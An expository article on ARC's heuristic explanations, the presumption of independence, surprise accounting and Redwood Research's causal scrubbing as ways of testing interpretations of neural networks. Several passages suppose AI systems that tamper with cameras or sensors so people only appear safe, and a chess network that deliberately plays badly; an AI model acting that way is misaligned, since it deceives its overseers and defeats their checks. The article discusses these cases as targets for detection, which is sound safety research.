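# How heuristic explanations relate to mechanistic interpretability and causal scrubbing

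## Circuits, proofs and the presumption of independence

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its behavior. Developers design the training process but not the computation the network learns, and they almost never understand that computation, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Researchers look for the parts responsible for a behavior and try to describe in ordinary language what each one does.

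A heuristic explanation, or heuristic argument, has the same aim as mechanistic interpretability but isn't written in ordinary language. It is a formal argument for a property of a network, written for a program to evaluate. Unlike a proof, it assumes there is no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, and *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) first set it out at length. Causal scrubbing and compact proofs lie between the two approaches. Causal scrubbing tests a human interpretation by swapping values inside the network, while compact proofs turn an interpretation into a short proof of a bound on the network's performance.

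### Weights, activations and circuits

A neural network is a long chain of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear functions. Its weights are numbers set during training and then fixed for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input on the way to an output. Most networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. Every layer adds its output to that vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how strongly to draw on each earlier token, mixes their vectors in those proportions, transforms the mixture and adds the result to the token's residual stream. Attention heads alternate with layers of neurons,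 which work on each token's vector separately.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular computation. The claim gives each component in the subset a role and implies, usually without stating it, that the rest of the network has little effect on the behavior being explained.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses an example from earlier work by Chris Olah and colleagues. In an image network, a neuron in an early layer and a neuron in a later layer both respond to curves, and a 5 × 5 grid of weights connects them. A reader can work out from those 25 weights how the early neuron drives the late one. But the late neuron has other inputs. If the network also contained an "anti-early curve detector" that cancelled the early neuron's contribution, the 25 weights would give a false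 picture of what the late neuron does. Interpretability researchers assume no such neuron exists unless somebody finds one, which most people would call reasonable.

Choosing the parts of a circuit is difficult because single neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads, so the architecture's own units may not be the right ones for understanding the computation. Networks can also compute in ways that people wouldn't expect. A small transformer learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) with Fourier transforms, a method that researchers recognized only in retrospect. For both reasons, researchers need to test even plausible explanations of a circuit.

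### Three kinds of ablation

The usual test is ablation, which replaces a component's activation with another value, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much the behavior degrades. What the test shows depends on the replacement value.

Zero ablation sets a component's activation to 0, which tests whether the rest of the network depends on the component's output at all. If a component outputs 10 on every input and later layers depend on that value, setting it to 0 breaks the behavior, even though the component carries no information about the input.

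Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over some dataset, so the constant 10 is unchanged. It tests whether the variation between inputs matters. Its weakness is that the average may be a value the component never outputs. Suppose a component outputs 10 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 12 when it is plural. If both are equally common, mean ablation gives the later layers an 11, which they never receive in normal operation, and their response to it may have little to do with how they process a 10 or a 12.

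Resampling ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input. The later layers then receive a 10 or a 12, though sometimes the wrong one for the present input, so the experiment tests whether the component's information about that input matters. The experimenter can also choose the other input to preserve some of that information. Suppose the interpretation holds that the component passes on only grammatical number. If the original subject is plural, swapping in the activation from another sentence with a plural subject should leave the verb unchanged. Causal scrubbing builds on such swaps. Resampling avoids the crudest artificial effects but not all of them, since two activations that are each realistic may never occur together.

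All of these are experiments on a sample of inputs, so they give evidence about similar inputs but can miss rare failures.

### What a proof would have to cover

A formal guarantee is a theorem about a network with particular weights. The theorem might be that the network answers correctly on at least 95% of inputs from a precisely defined distribution, or that no sufficiently small change to an input can change the output. If the accuracy claim is true and the set of inputs is finite, it can in principle be proved by running the network on every input and counting the correct answers.

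For a system with *n* on/off inputs, the exhaustive proof has 2ⁿ steps. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of only ten tokens, too many to check one by one in practice. A usable proof has to be shorter, so it has to exploit some structure in the weights and treat many inputs at once.

ARC doubts that this can work for large networks. A proof must account for every way the parts of the network might interact, including interactions incidental to the behavior. Each of these becomes an error term for which the proof must assume the worst case. In the image network, one would have to prove that no combination of other neurons acts as an anti-curve detector. ARC's doubt is a judgement, but it has plenty of precedent in mathematics, where proving that something has no hidden pattern is notoriously hard.

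*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of counting the primes between e^N and e^N + 1000*N*, where *N* is one billion. Roughly one in a billion integers of that size is prime, so the count should be about 1,000, and a mathematician would be quite confident that it lies between 500 and 2,000. Yet proving even these bounds may require a brute-force search that no computer could finish. The 2022 paper gives an example from physics. The usual statistical estimates of how a large physical system evolves would be badly wrong if the system gave rise to complex life. A proof that such an estimate is accurate would therefore have to show, among other things, that life is rare in that system, which nobody expects to derive from the equations of motion.

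### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians usually make a best guess when they lack a proof. For example, nobody has proved how often 0 appears among the decimal digits of pi, but treating the digits as uniformly random gives a best guess of 1/10. If we also assume that a 0 in one place has nothing to do with a 0 in the next, the guess for two 0s in a row is 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100. *Digits of pi* (Roba and Podnieks, 2025) describes as a popular belief the view that the digits of constants like pi behave like statistically independent random variables, even though the digits are fixed.

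The step from 1/10 to 1/100 applies what Christiano and colleagues call the presumption of independence. Given estimates for the probabilities of two events, and no information about how the events are related, one presumes that they are unrelated and multiplies the probabilities, so P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B). For quantities instead of events, the default guess for the average of a product is the product of the averages, E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]. Someone who has to name a number, and has no reason to expect either a positive or a negative correlation, has no basis for a different estimate. Christiano and colleagues stress that the principle is not new, since the mathematician Terence Tao had stated it in much the same form in a 2012 blog post. They add the question of whether anyone can make it precise enough for a program to apply.

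### Heuristic estimators

The program would be a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity *Y* and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of *Y*, which the later papers write as G(*Y* | arguments). It is most like a proof checker, which takes a statement and a purported proof and reports whether the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator always returns a number, even with no arguments, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict on the statement until it receives a valid proof or disproof. Neither program searches for arguments itself, so the quality of the estimator's guess depends on the arguments that people or other programs supply.

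In the running example of the 2024 paper, *Y* is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any arguments, the estimate for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate for *Y* is 90. A calculation showing that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A second calculation, showing that the digit for √102 is 4, lowers it to 90 again, and all twenty calculations together give the true value, 78. The first calculation was correct but moved the estimate slightly away from the true value. Christiano and colleagues accept this as unavoidable, because valid arguments can mislead by chance, and a person who picks arguments in order to mislead will usually succeed.

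An even smaller example shows the presumption of independence at work. Let *z* be a standard normal variable, a random number from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let *a* = *z* and *b* = *z*. What is the average of the product *ab*? Start with only the two means, both 0. Presuming independence, the estimate is

G(E[*ab*] | no arguments) = 0 × 0 = 0.

Next, somebody supplies an argument pointing out that *a* and *b* vary together, with a covariance of 1. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall in step.) For any two quantities with finite variance, the average of the product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

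G(E[*ab*] | the covariance is 1) = 0 × 0 + 1 = 1.

This is the right answer, because *ab* is *z*², and the average of *z*² is the variance of *z*.

The first estimate was defeasible, meaning that a further argument could overturn it. Given only the two means, 0 was the sensible guess, and it changed because of new information. A correct proof is not defeasible. If one had shown that the average was 0, no later observation about *a* and *b* could have made it 1.

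The probabilities in a heuristic argument account for ordinary statistical uncertainty but not for the chance that somebody will notice a relation the argument missed, so even a conclusion with probability 1 is defeasible. A random integer up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*, so the presumption of independence predicts about *N*/ln² *N* pairs of primes of the form (*x*, *x* + 2) up to *N* and, with probability 1, infinitely many in total. Known corrections raise the count by about 30%, and the conjecture that there are infinitely many is widely believed but unproved. The same reasoning also predicts, with probability 1, infinitely many prime pairs of the form (*x*, *x* + 1), but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive integers is even.

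Sometimes that relation is hard to see. For the equation *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ in positive integers, the basic argument also gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, but there is none. The correction depends on an identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Mathematicians found this identity centuries before they proved Fermat's last theorem, but it is far from obvious.

### Propagating means and covariances

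The correction from 0 to 1 extends to longer calculations. Christiano and colleagues apply it to an arithmetic circuit, which is a list of steps that each add or multiply two earlier values, starting from constants and independent standard normal inputs. This is unrelated to circuits in the interpretability sense. Mean propagation goes through the list in order and estimates the mean of every value. For a sum it adds the two means, which introduces no new error. For a product it multiplies them, which presumes independence, so it estimates the mean of *z*² as 0. Covariance propagation also estimates a variance for each value and a covariance for each pair of values, and for a product it adds the covariance of the two factors to the product of their means. It then needs the covariance of that product with every other value. This depends on three-way relations that it has not tracked, so it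 treats the values as jointly normal. In a sparse version that takes less computation, an argument is a list of pairs whose covariances are worth tracking, and every other covariance counts as 0.

Covariance propagation becomes inaccurate under repeated squaring. For a standard normal variable *z*, it gives the correct means of *z*² and *z*⁴, which are 1 and 3, but it gives 25 for the mean of *z*⁸, which is actually 105. The error arises because the method treats *z*² as normally distributed, although *z*² is never negative and has a long tail of large values. Tracking relations among three or more values at a time corrects such errors, but it takes more computation as the number of values grows.

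A worse failure is an impossible estimate. Let *X*, *Y* and *Z* each have mean 0 and variance 1, let the covariance of *X* with *Y* and that of *Y* with *Z* both be 0.9, and leave the covariance of *X* with *Z* off the list. The sparse method treats the missing covariance as 0 and estimates the average of (*X* − 2*Y* + *Z*)² as −1.2, but the average of a squared real quantity can't be negative. In this small case, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is a better default for the missing covariance and raises the estimate to 0.42. For relations among many values at once, the 2022 paper offers no fix that avoids an exponential slowdown.

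A heuristic estimator ought to respect proofs. If an argument proves that a quantity is at least 0, the estimate should not fall below 0. Christiano and colleagues also ask that estimates add up correctly, that the estimate of a constant be the constant itself, and that irrelevant or repeated arguments change nothing. With the presumption of independence, this makes six properties, and in 2022 they knew of no estimator that had them all. Two years later, Christiano and colleagues proposed that an estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors, but they found obstacles to each way they tried to make this requirement exact. G therefore stands for an algorithm that researchers would like to have, and only partial versions exist, such as covariance propagation.

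ARC's interest in such an algorithm grew out of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model's internal computation indicates about the world when its outputs don't reveal it. For example, a model might predict that a camera will show a smiling face either because a smiling person will be in the room or because somebody will have tampered with the camera. The prediction is the same in both cases.

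Running the model on more samples would not necessarily separate the two cases. Sampling fits the bare definition of a heuristic estimator because it returns a best guess, but it works from outputs. Christiano and colleagues want what they call a deductive estimator for this purpose. It reasons forward from the definition of the network to its behavior, as a proof does, but it may presume independence wherever nobody has shown a connection.

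## The case for a mathematical definition of explanation

ARC argues that people who analyze circuits already presume independence, but informally. For example, when they conclude from 25 weights that an early curve detector drives a late one, they presume that no "anti-early curve detector" cancels the effect.

A little algebra makes the assumption visible. Collapse the 25 weights into a single weight *w* and ignore the nonlinearity, so that the late neuron's input is *L* = *wE* + *R*, where *E* is the early detector's activation and *R* is the sum of everything else that feeds the late neuron. Then

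Cov(*L*, *E*) = *w* Var(*E*) + Cov(*R*, *E*).

Circuit analysis takes the first term from the weights and sets the second, Cov(*R*, *E*), to 0. This would be wrong if there were also an anti-early detector, which would add −*wE* to *R*. If nothing else in *R* were related to *E*, the two terms would cancel, and the neurons would be uncorrelated despite the large weight between them. A proof would have to bound Cov(*R*, *E*), whereas a heuristic explanation leaves it at 0 until someone supplies an argument about another neuron.

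The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to add a definition of explanation exact enough for a program to find and use such explanations without a person judging whether they are convincing. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2022 paper on the presumption of independence, argued for this in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022).

### An explanation specific enough to use

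Christiano returns to the model that often predicts a smiling face on camera. An explanation of this behavior could be true but useless. For example, one could say that the training footage contained many faces and the model learned to predict footage well. That explanation applies equally well whether the camera is filming a real person or has been tampered with. A useful explanation has to hold in the first case and fail in the second, so it has to depend on what the model's internal computation represents about the room.

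He offers a caricature in which researchers find a single neuron for "there is a person in front of the camera". They check by experiment that faces appear on camera when the neuron is on, and that it tends to fire when one would expect a person to be there. If the neuron does track people, it will be off when the predicted footage shows a face only because someone tampered with the camera. The usual explanation then no longer accounts for the face, and a program could raise an alarm.

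Christiano doesn't expect a real model to contain such a neuron. The information might lie in a direction (a weighted combination of many neurons) or in some nonlinear function of the activations. In each case, he thinks finding the representation is the hard part of explaining the face, and interpretability researchers have to find it too. He says ARC's plan needs interpretability to make progress and won't remove the need to solve some of the same core problems. ARC's main contribution could be a precise goal, which might let researchers automate the work or at least guide their experiments.

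At that time, ARC planned to define explanations formally, find sufficiently specific explanations for important behaviors, and check whether a new instance of a behavior happens because of a known explanation. Christiano expected significant progress on the definition and the check within six months. He had no simple argument for why finding explanations should be feasible, and he thought the plan was most likely to fail at this step.

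### Explanations that nobody reads

Interpretability researchers often look for explanations that are small or that a person can follow, but ARC would accept any explanation that a program can use. Christiano thinks finding a human-comprehensible explanation is probably significantly harder than finding any explanation at all, and in this sense he calls ARC's goal relatively unambitious.

In the discussion under Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), a reader asked what good an unreadable explanation of a chess-playing network would do. ARC answered that the explanation should let a program estimate how often the network wins from a given position against a given opponent, with less computation than playing the games would take. It should also help to find some positions where the network plays badly, by identifying an assumption that its good play depends on and that those positions violate.

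Suppose the network plays badly on purpose in some positions. The estimated chance of winning would fall in those positions, because the explanation would have to include whatever mechanism makes trying raise the chance of a win. The words "not trying" would never appear in the output of ARC's system. A person would not learn the rules of chess from the explanation, and a program could extract them only if somebody asked a precise question whose answer was the rules.

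ARC's goal could also turn out to be harder than ordinary interpretability. Christiano concedes that an explanation people find intuitively valid may not be a valid heuristic argument in the formal sense his plan requires, and that this is hard to judge without a better definition of heuristic argument. The imaginary person-neuron might be an example. Two successful experiments would persuade most readers that the neuron tracks people, but they wouldn't provide a derivation from the weights of why it fires when it does.

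He was nonetheless "tentatively optimistic" that likely forms of mechanistic interpretability would be enough for ARC's purposes, and that obstacles to ARC's plan would probably have counterparts in mechanistic interpretability. He thought so because the possible counterexamples he had in mind, and his intuitions about computational difficulty, seemed to apply to both kinds of explanation. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he still describes ambitious mechanistic interpretability, the kind strong enough to train a model against, as quite similar to ARC's agenda. He says people should analyze both in the same way, though he thinks ARC's approach is significantly more likely to work.

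### Explanation as a search problem

If a program can check and score explanations, finding one becomes a search problem with an easily computed objective. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their weights in many small steps, might then be able to find explanations too. It can't do this if the only test of an explanation is whether a person finds it enlightening.

A search for explanations also has to finish in reasonable time. Christiano's first hope is that explanations are no larger than the models they explain. For example, the words "happy" and "smile" are correlated in the output of GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters. Perhaps a heuristic argument for that correlation needs no more parameters than the model has. No person could read an argument that large, but a computer could look for it while training the model.

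Suppose someone found a model of *n* bits by searching through all 2ⁿ candidates. If the explanation also fits in *n* bits, trying every explanation takes no more attempts than trying every model did. Real training improves a model gradually, so the argument has to work step by step. Given a good explanation of the model before a small change, the explanation should need to change no more than the model did. Christiano makes this argument for a local search, which tries random changes and keeps those that reduce the error, and he thinks the case of gradient descent would plausibly follow.

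He then points out that the hope isn't quite right as it stands. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on or off by a fixed rule that depends on their neighbors. The rule might take 200 bits to write down, yet a correlation between patterns on the grid might only make sense in terms of one particular arrangement of 250 cells. So an explanation can be arbitrarily larger than the system it explains.

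He has another way to find the explanation in this case. A glider is a small arrangement of cells that travels across the grid. If gliders explain why two patterns often appear together, the grid must be large enough for gliders to emerge frequently from random starting cells. A search that uses as much computation as the simulation should therefore find gliders about as quickly as they emerge in the simulation. This leads him to conjecture that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. He claims only that the conjecture looks plausible and that ARC had found no clear counterexample.

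Four years later, in *Returning to ARC*, he considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He takes encouragement from the history of mathematics, where people working by hand have found thousands of interesting phenomena and reliably explained them. The comparison is only suggestive, since mathematicians can choose to work on phenomena that look explainable, and there is no reason to expect gradient descent to favor networks that are easy to explain. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

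ARC has also changed what it is looking for. In 2022 it imagined a single estimator that takes a quantity and an argument about that quantity. In a 2026 reply to David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher who criticizes the plan in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025), ARC described a family of estimators G_*m*(*X* | π) instead. Here *X* is the quantity, π is the explanation and *m* is the amount of computation available. If *X* comes from a randomly chosen network, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes that a single π of roughly a trillion parameters will work for all typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes *n* bits to state may need another *n* bits of advice. The explanation would then cover everything the network has learned, and the estimator would handle unstructured detail by using more computation.

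### If the search fails

Christiano also argues, to people who doubt that the search can work, that its failure might reveal a deeper problem. An AI system might choose actions by their predicted consequences. Some actions keep people safe, and others tamper with the sensors so that people only appear to be safe. If real safety keeps getting harder to achieve, for instance because hostile AI systems become more sophisticated, tampering will eventually be more common than real safety among the actions that lead to good-looking sensor readings. Anyone who relies on such a system needs a way to tell the two kinds of action apart.

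"Tractability of discrimination" is Christiano's name for the assumption that one can efficiently find a program to do this. If the assumption is false, even perfect labels for arbitrarily complicated situations would not be enough to train a model to report whether people are safe. In an important sense, the original model would contain no knowledge of the tampering to elicit.

Primality testing gives a small example of discrimination. Some quick tests for "probable primes" accept every prime but also accept certain composite numbers, such as 561, for a different reason. Christiano wanted to know whether one could mechanically turn a test for probable primes into a probabilistic test for primes, so that a program could tell the two reasons apart without a number theorist's help.

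In 2022 he had no strong argument that discrimination or explanation is always feasible, and no compelling counterexample to either. His intuition is that an argument for discrimination would more likely than not suggest one for explanation, but it's conceivable that a trained classifier could separate tampering from safety while nobody could find an explanation of either. So the argument gives people who care about alignment much more reason to investigate the search for explanations than to expect it to succeed.

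### Counting surprise in bits

A search for explanations needs a score, and ARC's proposal is surprise accounting. The idea is to ask how surprising a phenomenon still is to someone who has the explanation, and then to charge for the explanation as well:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

Both terms are in bits. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit. The first term counts the choices in the explanation that happened to work out, which amounts to counting its free parameters. The second measures how unlikely the phenomenon would be by chance, given the explanation. The two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but they can be added because they share a unit.

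ARC's worked example is a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. The same eight TRUE/FALSE inputs feed both the top and bottom halves of the circuit, and a final gate combines the two results. The gates look random, but the circuit seems to output TRUE whatever the inputs are.

There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, and with no explanation, the output for each could be TRUE or FALSE. The total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.

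The simplest useful observation is that the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs. Specifying OR instead of AND takes 1 bit, and the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits, for a total of about 107 bits. This is a large improvement, but it is far from a proof that the output is always TRUE.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, and the final gate's two inputs form another pair, for a total of 15. In the first layer, exactly one member of each pair has a NOT, while in later layers either both have one or neither does. If the AND and OR gates were otherwise random, this pattern would give the final gate's two inputs a correlation of −0.125 and raise the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. Stating the pattern takes 15 bits and removes just over 15 bits of the remaining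 surprise, so the total barely changes.

It becomes useful when combined with a third observation, that the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. These 7 pairs add 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (*A* AND *B*) equals (NOT *A*) OR (NOT *B*), for example, so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, so the final OR is always TRUE and no surprise remains. The total is 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits.

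In this example the best explanation is also a proof, but that won't hold in general. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, whose outputs look random by design, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating them as random. One can judge when to stop looking for a better explanation by comparing the total with the amount of optimization that produced the phenomenon. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better one. ARC's example circuit has no further structure except by accident, because its designer chose the top half at random, copied it and negated the copy.

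The same accounting helps determine whether a lookup table, a list of inputs with their outputs, counts as an explanation. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A table of its answers takes 1,000 bits and leaves no surprise. Now suppose somebody finds a rule that takes 50 bits to state and predicts 900 of the answers. If the explanation gives each prediction a 90% chance of being right, about 469 bits of surprise remain, for a total of 519, so the rule is the better explanation. If the network has memorized unrelated facts, no such rule exists. In that case, ARC considers the table a good enough explanation, even though most readers would feel that it explains nothing.

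The number of bits depends on which alternatives one considers. Specifying OR takes 1 bit because the only alternative was AND and the two seemed equally likely. The weights of a trained network have no given set of alternatives, so somebody has to decide what an unremarkable network would look like before counting bits. Surprise accounting is still informal in this respect. ARC's rough plan for using it was to set up a generic explanation with free parameters and adjust them by gradient descent to minimize total surprise, doing this alongside the model's training to account for how training shaped the model.

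A short description of a network can also take a lot of computation to run. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned to play board games without a training set. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, specifies every weight, but running that program means training AlphaZero again. He suggests that a useful explanation might be a sequence of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. He describes this part of the agenda as half-baked and says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

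### Whether the plan only moves the difficulty

Christiano raises the objection that ARC may have put the whole hard part of alignment inside the phrase "finding explanations", as in a shell game, so that solving the rest would achieve nothing. He replies that alignment has traditionally involved serious conceptual difficulties that prevent people from even defining what they want. Turning these into a well-posed search problem would be progress on part of the difficulty, even if nobody could carry out the search in every case.

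He lists some benefits that would remain. Algorithms that fail in the worst case might still find explanations in practice. A precise goal would let researchers measure whether interpretability is succeeding, and perhaps whether it is working well enough for the models people actually build. Interpretability researchers would also learn the central difficulty of their own problem from cases where the search looks hopeless.

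Christiano's reply depends on a definition that ARC doesn't have yet, so the search problem is less well-posed than the reply requires. The 2026 overview of ARC's research acknowledges that the organization uses the word "mechanistic" without a clear definition. It also says that nobody has turned the check on whether a model does well "for the wrong reasons" into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. Christiano had expected significant progress on these two parts of the plan within six months.

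ARC has meanwhile reoriented around a narrower target, which *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. The summary of a talk by Hilton (2025), *Low probability estimation*, suggests that this target could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability tied to practical value, because an analysis of a network's structure would have to estimate the network's behavior at least as well as sampling does.

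Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, gave his own best case for the agenda in the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*. He bases it on an intermediate goal, which is to develop a formal framework for heuristic arguments far enough that researchers can convincingly apply it to neural networks. His case does not rest on the large alignment plan that Matolcsi criticizes, or on the chance that the work will produce something useful along the way. The proposed applications, such as estimating the probability of rare failures, would then serve as a proof of concept, and ARC could revise them.

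He thinks such a framework would be useful for essentially the same reason people think exhaustive mechanistic interpretability would be. This makes the case less dependent on any one application, but it also gives people who doubt the value of exhaustive interpretability no separate reason to want the formal version. Hilton conceded to Matolcsi that realistic uses can't avoid regularities a model has simply learned from its data. He also basically agreed that explaining everything in a network is a daunting ambition, and said ARC's top priority should be to find and test concrete points of disagreement.

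## The case for testing interpretations by causal scrubbing

ARC has not yet defined a kind of explanation that a program could check against a network's weights. But a program can already score a human interpretation if it can run experiments on the network. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in December 2022 by Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gives a general method for doing this. The method turns an interpretation into a large set of activation swaps that should preserve the network's behavior if the interpretation is correct, makes all the swaps together, and measures how much of the behavior remains.

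Before causal scrubbing, researchers designed their tests case by case. In a small transformer that does modular addition with Fourier transforms, they zeroed the frequencies they believed important and the error rose sharply, while zeroing other frequencies had no effect. For another well-known circuit, they offered six lines of evidence. A reader has to understand both the interpretation and the network in depth to judge whether such evidence is enough, and this gets harder with larger models and bigger teams. Redwood wanted something closer to property-based testing in software, where a programmer states a property and the computer generates the test cases.

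### What a hypothesis consists of

The method explains an average, E[*f*(*x*)], where *f* is a function that returns a number and the input *x* is drawn from a dataset *D*. Usually *f* contains both the network and its loss, a measure of error that is low when the network gives the correct answer a high probability, so *x* has to include the correct answer.

A hypothesis is a triple (*G*, *I*, *c*):

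- *G* is a computational graph of the model. Its nodes are computations, its edges carry values between them, and its output equals *f*(*x*) on every input.
- *I* is the interpretation, a second graph whose nodes compute things a person can name, such as whether a number is greater than 3.
- *c* is a correspondence that assigns each node of *I* its own node of *G*. Wherever *I* has an edge between two nodes, *G* must have an edge between their counterparts.

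Any part of *G* without a counterpart in *I* is unimportant to the behavior, according to the hypothesis.

Researchers may divide up *G* however they like, as long as the output stays exactly the same. If they think a layer of neurons approximately computes a function *g*, they can rewrite the layer's output as *g*(*x*) plus a remainder, layer(*x*) − *g*(*x*), and include only *g* in the interpretation. If *g* is a poor guess, the remainder will contain information that matters, and the test will detect this.

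The correspondence matches nodes but doesn't specify which activation stands for "yes" and which for "no". The algorithm therefore tests a weaker claim, that any two inputs with the same value at a node of *I* are interchangeable at the matching node of *G*. Replacing "greater than 3" with "at most 3" and adjusting the rest of the interpretation to fit would not change the score.

### One run of the algorithm

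Redwood's toy network receives three numbers and predicts a True/False label. Nodes A, B and C read the numbers, and D combines their outputs. Under the hypothesis, A computes whether the first number exceeds 3, B computes whether the second does, D computes whether at least one of the two does, and C and the third number don't matter.

The inputs (5, 6, 7, True) and (8, 0, 4, True) both have a first number above 3, so A's activation on one should work equally well for the other. The same holds for D, because each input has at least one qualifying number. B's activations are not directly interchangeable, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not.

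The algorithm works backward from the output and makes such replacements at every node. A run that starts from (5, 6, 7, True) might go as follows. (The inputs other than Redwood's two are made up for illustration, without their labels.)

1. Keep the label, True. On (5, 6, 7) the interpretation gives "yes" at D, so draw a random input that also gives "yes" at D. Suppose the draw is (8, 0, 4).
2. To compute D, the algorithm needs activations for A, B and C. On (8, 0, 4) the interpretation gives "yes" at A and "no" at B. Draw an input with "yes" at A, such as (9, 1, 2), and another with "no" at B, such as (7, 2, 6). Since C is unimportant, draw any input for it, such as (0, 3, 8).
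3. Only the first number matters to A, so keep the 9 and take the other two numbers from a random input. A might then run on (9, 5, 4). Only the second number matters to B, so keep the 2 and replace the others, which might give (4, 2, 1).
4. Run C on (0, 3, 8), pass all three activations to D, and compute the loss of D's answer against the label True.

The numbers 5, 6 and 7 are gone, and only the label remains. B has even received an input on which its test gives a different answer than for (5, 6, 7). The recursion allows this because D's input was first changed to (8, 0, 4), for which the right answer at B is "no". If the hypothesis is correct, D should still return "yes".

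Averaging the result over many runs gives the scrubbed expectation, which Redwood compares with the ordinary average, E[*f*(*x*)]. Redwood treats the gap between the two as a reasonable proxy for faithfulness, but doesn't guarantee that an interpretation with a small gap is a good one.

When several unimportant values feed the same node, the algorithm takes them all from one random input. Otherwise the score would depend on arbitrary choices in drawing the graph, such as whether an attention layer is one node or one node per head. Values on different paths can come from different inputs, so the algorithm in effect unfolds the network into a tree with a separate copy of the input for every path.

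The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* (2022) proves that this procedure randomizes the copies of the input as much as possible (maximum entropy) while ensuring that each node of the interpretation still receives the same joint distribution of values as when all the copies are identical. The test therefore breaks every relation the hypothesis doesn't mention, which is similar to the presumption of independence. Redwood acknowledges ARC's strong influence and likewise regards interpretations as defeasible.

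### Why the swaps happen together, and why they use real activations

A simpler test would replace one component at a time, but it can miss redundancy. If two heads carry the same information and either is enough, replacing one leaves the behavior intact and makes that head look unimportant, even though replacing both breaks the behavior. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, argues in the discussion under *Causal Scrubbing* that the method's core contribution is a single number for the whole explanation. He doesn't see how to get that number without applying every intervention at once.

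When researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that its output carries no relevant information about the current input. Redwood prefers resampling to zero or mean ablation because resampling fits this meaning.

One argument for resampling a module's activity instead of setting it to zero is that zeroing can hide the module's role. Suppose a network normally uses modules M1 and M2, but a third module, M3, takes over when M2 is inactive. Training with dropout, which randomly switches components off, could produce such a backup. Setting M2 to zero activates M3, so performance hardly changes and M2 appears to do nothing. Resampling M2 leaves it active but with the wrong information, so performance drops, which shows that the network uses M2.

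The other argument concerns a network that predicts a quantity and happens to give larger answers when some irrelevant module outputs its average value. Mean ablation will then seem to harm performance on data where the network guesses too high, and to improve it where the guesses are too low. Both results would be artifacts of using the average, and resampling avoids them.

### A network that checks parentheses

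Redwood first applied the method to a transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers with two attention heads each, and it classifies 99.99% of the random strings in the experiment correctly. The team had already studied it by hand and had a detailed account of how it works.

A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and no parenthesis closes before it opens. The string ")(" meets the first condition but not the second. One can check the second by reading from right to left, adding 1 to a running depth for each ")" and subtracting 1 for each "(". If the depth ever falls below 0, the string is unbalanced.

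The team's broadest claim is that only three heads pass important information directly to the output. Two of them check that the counts are equal and that the string starts with "(", and the third checks that the depth never goes negative. Scrubbing everything else left 93% of the performance.

The team then made the account more specific by adding the claim that the two counting heads read only the position of the first parenthesis, where an earlier head has recorded the overall proportion of opening parentheses. This lowered the figure to 88%. When the team instead added a claim about how the third head collects a separate depth check from each position, the figure fell to 84%. With all the claims included, it fell to 72%.

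Some decline was to be expected, because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements. The combined test can use up to 51 different inputs in a single run. The claim about the depth checks is especially vulnerable because the third head classifies a string as unbalanced if any position signals a failure, and the test takes each position's signal from a different string. Even if the claimed check is nearly right at each position, one false failure signal among 40 can change the answer. So the scrubbed network did badly on balanced strings and much better on unbalanced ones. Redwood concluded that its account was reasonable but subtly wrong in several ways, either because it missed paths that carry information or because it got some features slightly wrong.

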